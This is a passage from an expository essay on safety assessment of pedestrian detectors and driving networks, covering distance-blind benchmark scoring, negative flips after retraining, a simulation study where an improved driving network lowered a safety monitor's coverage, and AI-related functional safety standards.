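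This problem is older than deep learning. The HOG tests of 2011 used average precision, which counts each object equally regardless of distance. In 2005, Dalal and Triggs scored their detector on separate windows, with each pedestrian scaled to a standard size, so the result did not account for distance.

The Caltech pedestrian benchmark, which dates from 2009, took some account of distance. Its organisers grouped pedestrians by their height in the image, and the usual ranking left out anyone shorter than 50 pixels. Height in pixels is roughly proportional to

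*real height / distance*,

so it is an imperfect substitute. A child 1.2 metres tall at 20 metres looks as tall as a 1.8-metre adult at 30 metres. The score would put them in the same group, although the car has 10 metres less in which to stop for the child. Within each group, every missed person still counted the same.

Engineers can fix this part of the problem for any detector by reporting results separately for people within the stopping distance. A harder problem is that the test images may contain few dangerous situations. Sahu and Carlan conclude that performance on such data gives little confidence when used as evidence in a safety argument.

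### Changing a rule, a weight or a network

After finding an error, engineers have to remove it without causing new ones. In 2021, Yan and colleagues used the term *negative flip* for an image that the old version of a classifier got right and the new version gets wrong. If an update repairs a share *r* of all test images and breaks a share *b*, then

*new accuracy − old accuracy = r − b*.

An improvement from 90% to 92% is consistent with any *b* from zero to 8%. If *b* were 8%, all of the new version's errors would be on images the old version got right, and the average would not show this.

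Changing a hand-written rule can also cause negative flips, but engineers can often list the affected inputs. For example, if MIT had lowered its speed threshold, only objects with a measured speed between the old and new values would have changed category.

Changing the HOG detector's threshold is equally easy to analyse. Raising it removes detections whose scores lie between the old and new values and never adds any. Retraining is more complicated because it can change every weight. If the weights change by *Δw* and the constant by *Δb*, the score of a window changes by

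*Δw · x + Δb*.

The same adjustment that rejects a postbox may therefore reject a person with a similar outline. There is a limit to the damage, though. If rescaling limits the length of *x* to about 10.2, no score can change by more than

*10.2 ‖Δw‖ + |Δb|*.

For example, if *‖Δw‖* is 0.05 and *Δb* is 0.1, a window's score can change by at most about 0.61. With a threshold of zero, every window that scored above 0.61 before the update is still a detection afterwards, including untested windows. It is unclear whether carmakers ever used such a check, so it hardly counts as an established remedy.

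Retraining a deep network changes its features as well as its final decision, and no comparably simple limit applies. Salay and colleagues add that variation between training runs makes it hard to reuse an earlier safety assessment. Retraining may also fail to fix the defect. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, tried to repair defects that coverage-driven tests had revealed. They retrained networks on adversarial examples from gradient-based attacks, a common way to make networks more robust, but this did not remove the defects.

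The traffic-sign experiment of 2017 offers some evidence that retraining SVMs has side effects too. With simulated pictures in the training data, the HOG classifier with an SVM improved in rain but got worse on codec errors, while the network improved in snow but got worse on lens blur. These are average changes, some small enough to be chance, and they don't show how many individual signs flipped. Unwanted side effects of retraining are therefore probably not unique to deep learning. To find out whether their extent differs between networks and SVMs, researchers would need to count negative flips for both on the same pictures.

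### A better controller and a less effective monitor

An update can also weaken another part of the car. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) trained a neural network to drive a simulated car and saved it at five stages of training. They paired it with a hand-written safety monitor that estimated obstacles' distance and relative speed from two successive lidar scans and could brake the car.

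Each version of the network drove 2,400 trips through a simulated city. Terrosi and colleagues then replayed the trips with the monitor able to brake in the last two seconds before a crash. The monitor's *coverage* is the share of crashes it prevented (and has nothing to do with code coverage). If the network alone crashes *c* times per kilometre and the monitor's coverage is *m*, the complete car crashes

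*c (1 − m)*

times per kilometre. The table compares the second and fifth versions of the network.

| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor | Monitor's coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
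| Twice as many of both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

The later network crashed less on its own in all four kinds of traffic, but the car with both the network and the monitor crashed more. The network had learned to avoid many of the situations the monitor could handle, so a larger share of the remaining ones were too difficult for the monitor. An engineer who assumed the monitor's coverage had stayed the same would have underestimated the later car's crash rate by 39% on average.

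The increase seen in normal traffic is small enough to be due to chance. The simulated car was far more dangerous than any real one, and all five versions came from a single training run. Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect can occur, not as an estimate of how often it does.

The formula would also apply to software without a neural network. If a programmer fixed only those errors in a hand-written controller that the monitor would have caught, the monitor's coverage would fall too. Terrosi and colleagues see the difference in development practice, because developers retrain networks often and have no documentation of the changes that could directly support verification. If a car had a deep network and a rule-based backup, developers would have to test the two together again for each new version of the network.

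### Where the AI standards draw the line

IEC 61508, the general industrial standard behind ISO 26262, recommends against using artificial intelligence, whereas ISO/PAS 8800 sets out how to use it in road vehicles. Abbaspour and colleagues report that ISO/PAS 8800 recommends following its guidelines whenever a safety-critical component contains an AI model, particularly if engineers can link a risk directly to the model's behaviour. On this wording, the guidelines apply regardless of how many layers the model has. The HOG detector's linear SVM also learns from examples, so they would seem to apply to it as well as to a deep network.

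Abbaspour and colleagues also describe a gap between the older standards. They analysed a hands-off steering function that might switch on when it shouldn't. An ASIL depends on how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how well the driver can control it. Because the driver remains responsible for the car, the rating was "QM" (quality management), which means ISO 26262 requires no special safety measures. But when they analysed the function under ISO 21448, they found that a wrong activation could cause severe injuries. They conclude that engineers should examine AI components for such hazards even when the rating is QM.

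That seems sensible, but the gap isn't specific to AI, because none of the three factors depends on how the software works. A hand-written program that recognised motorways would get the same rating for the same function, and could cause the same injuries without any fault in its code.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and artificial intelligence, sorts AI technology by how far established methods still work on it. Existing safety standards are sufficient for Class I. They are not sufficient for Class II, but engineers can identify other methods that provide the necessary properties. For Class III, engineers cannot identify such methods. These classes roughly correspond to whether a remedy is lost and whether anything can replace it. Two deep networks may belong to different classes, and a network's class could change if someone found a reliable coverage measure.
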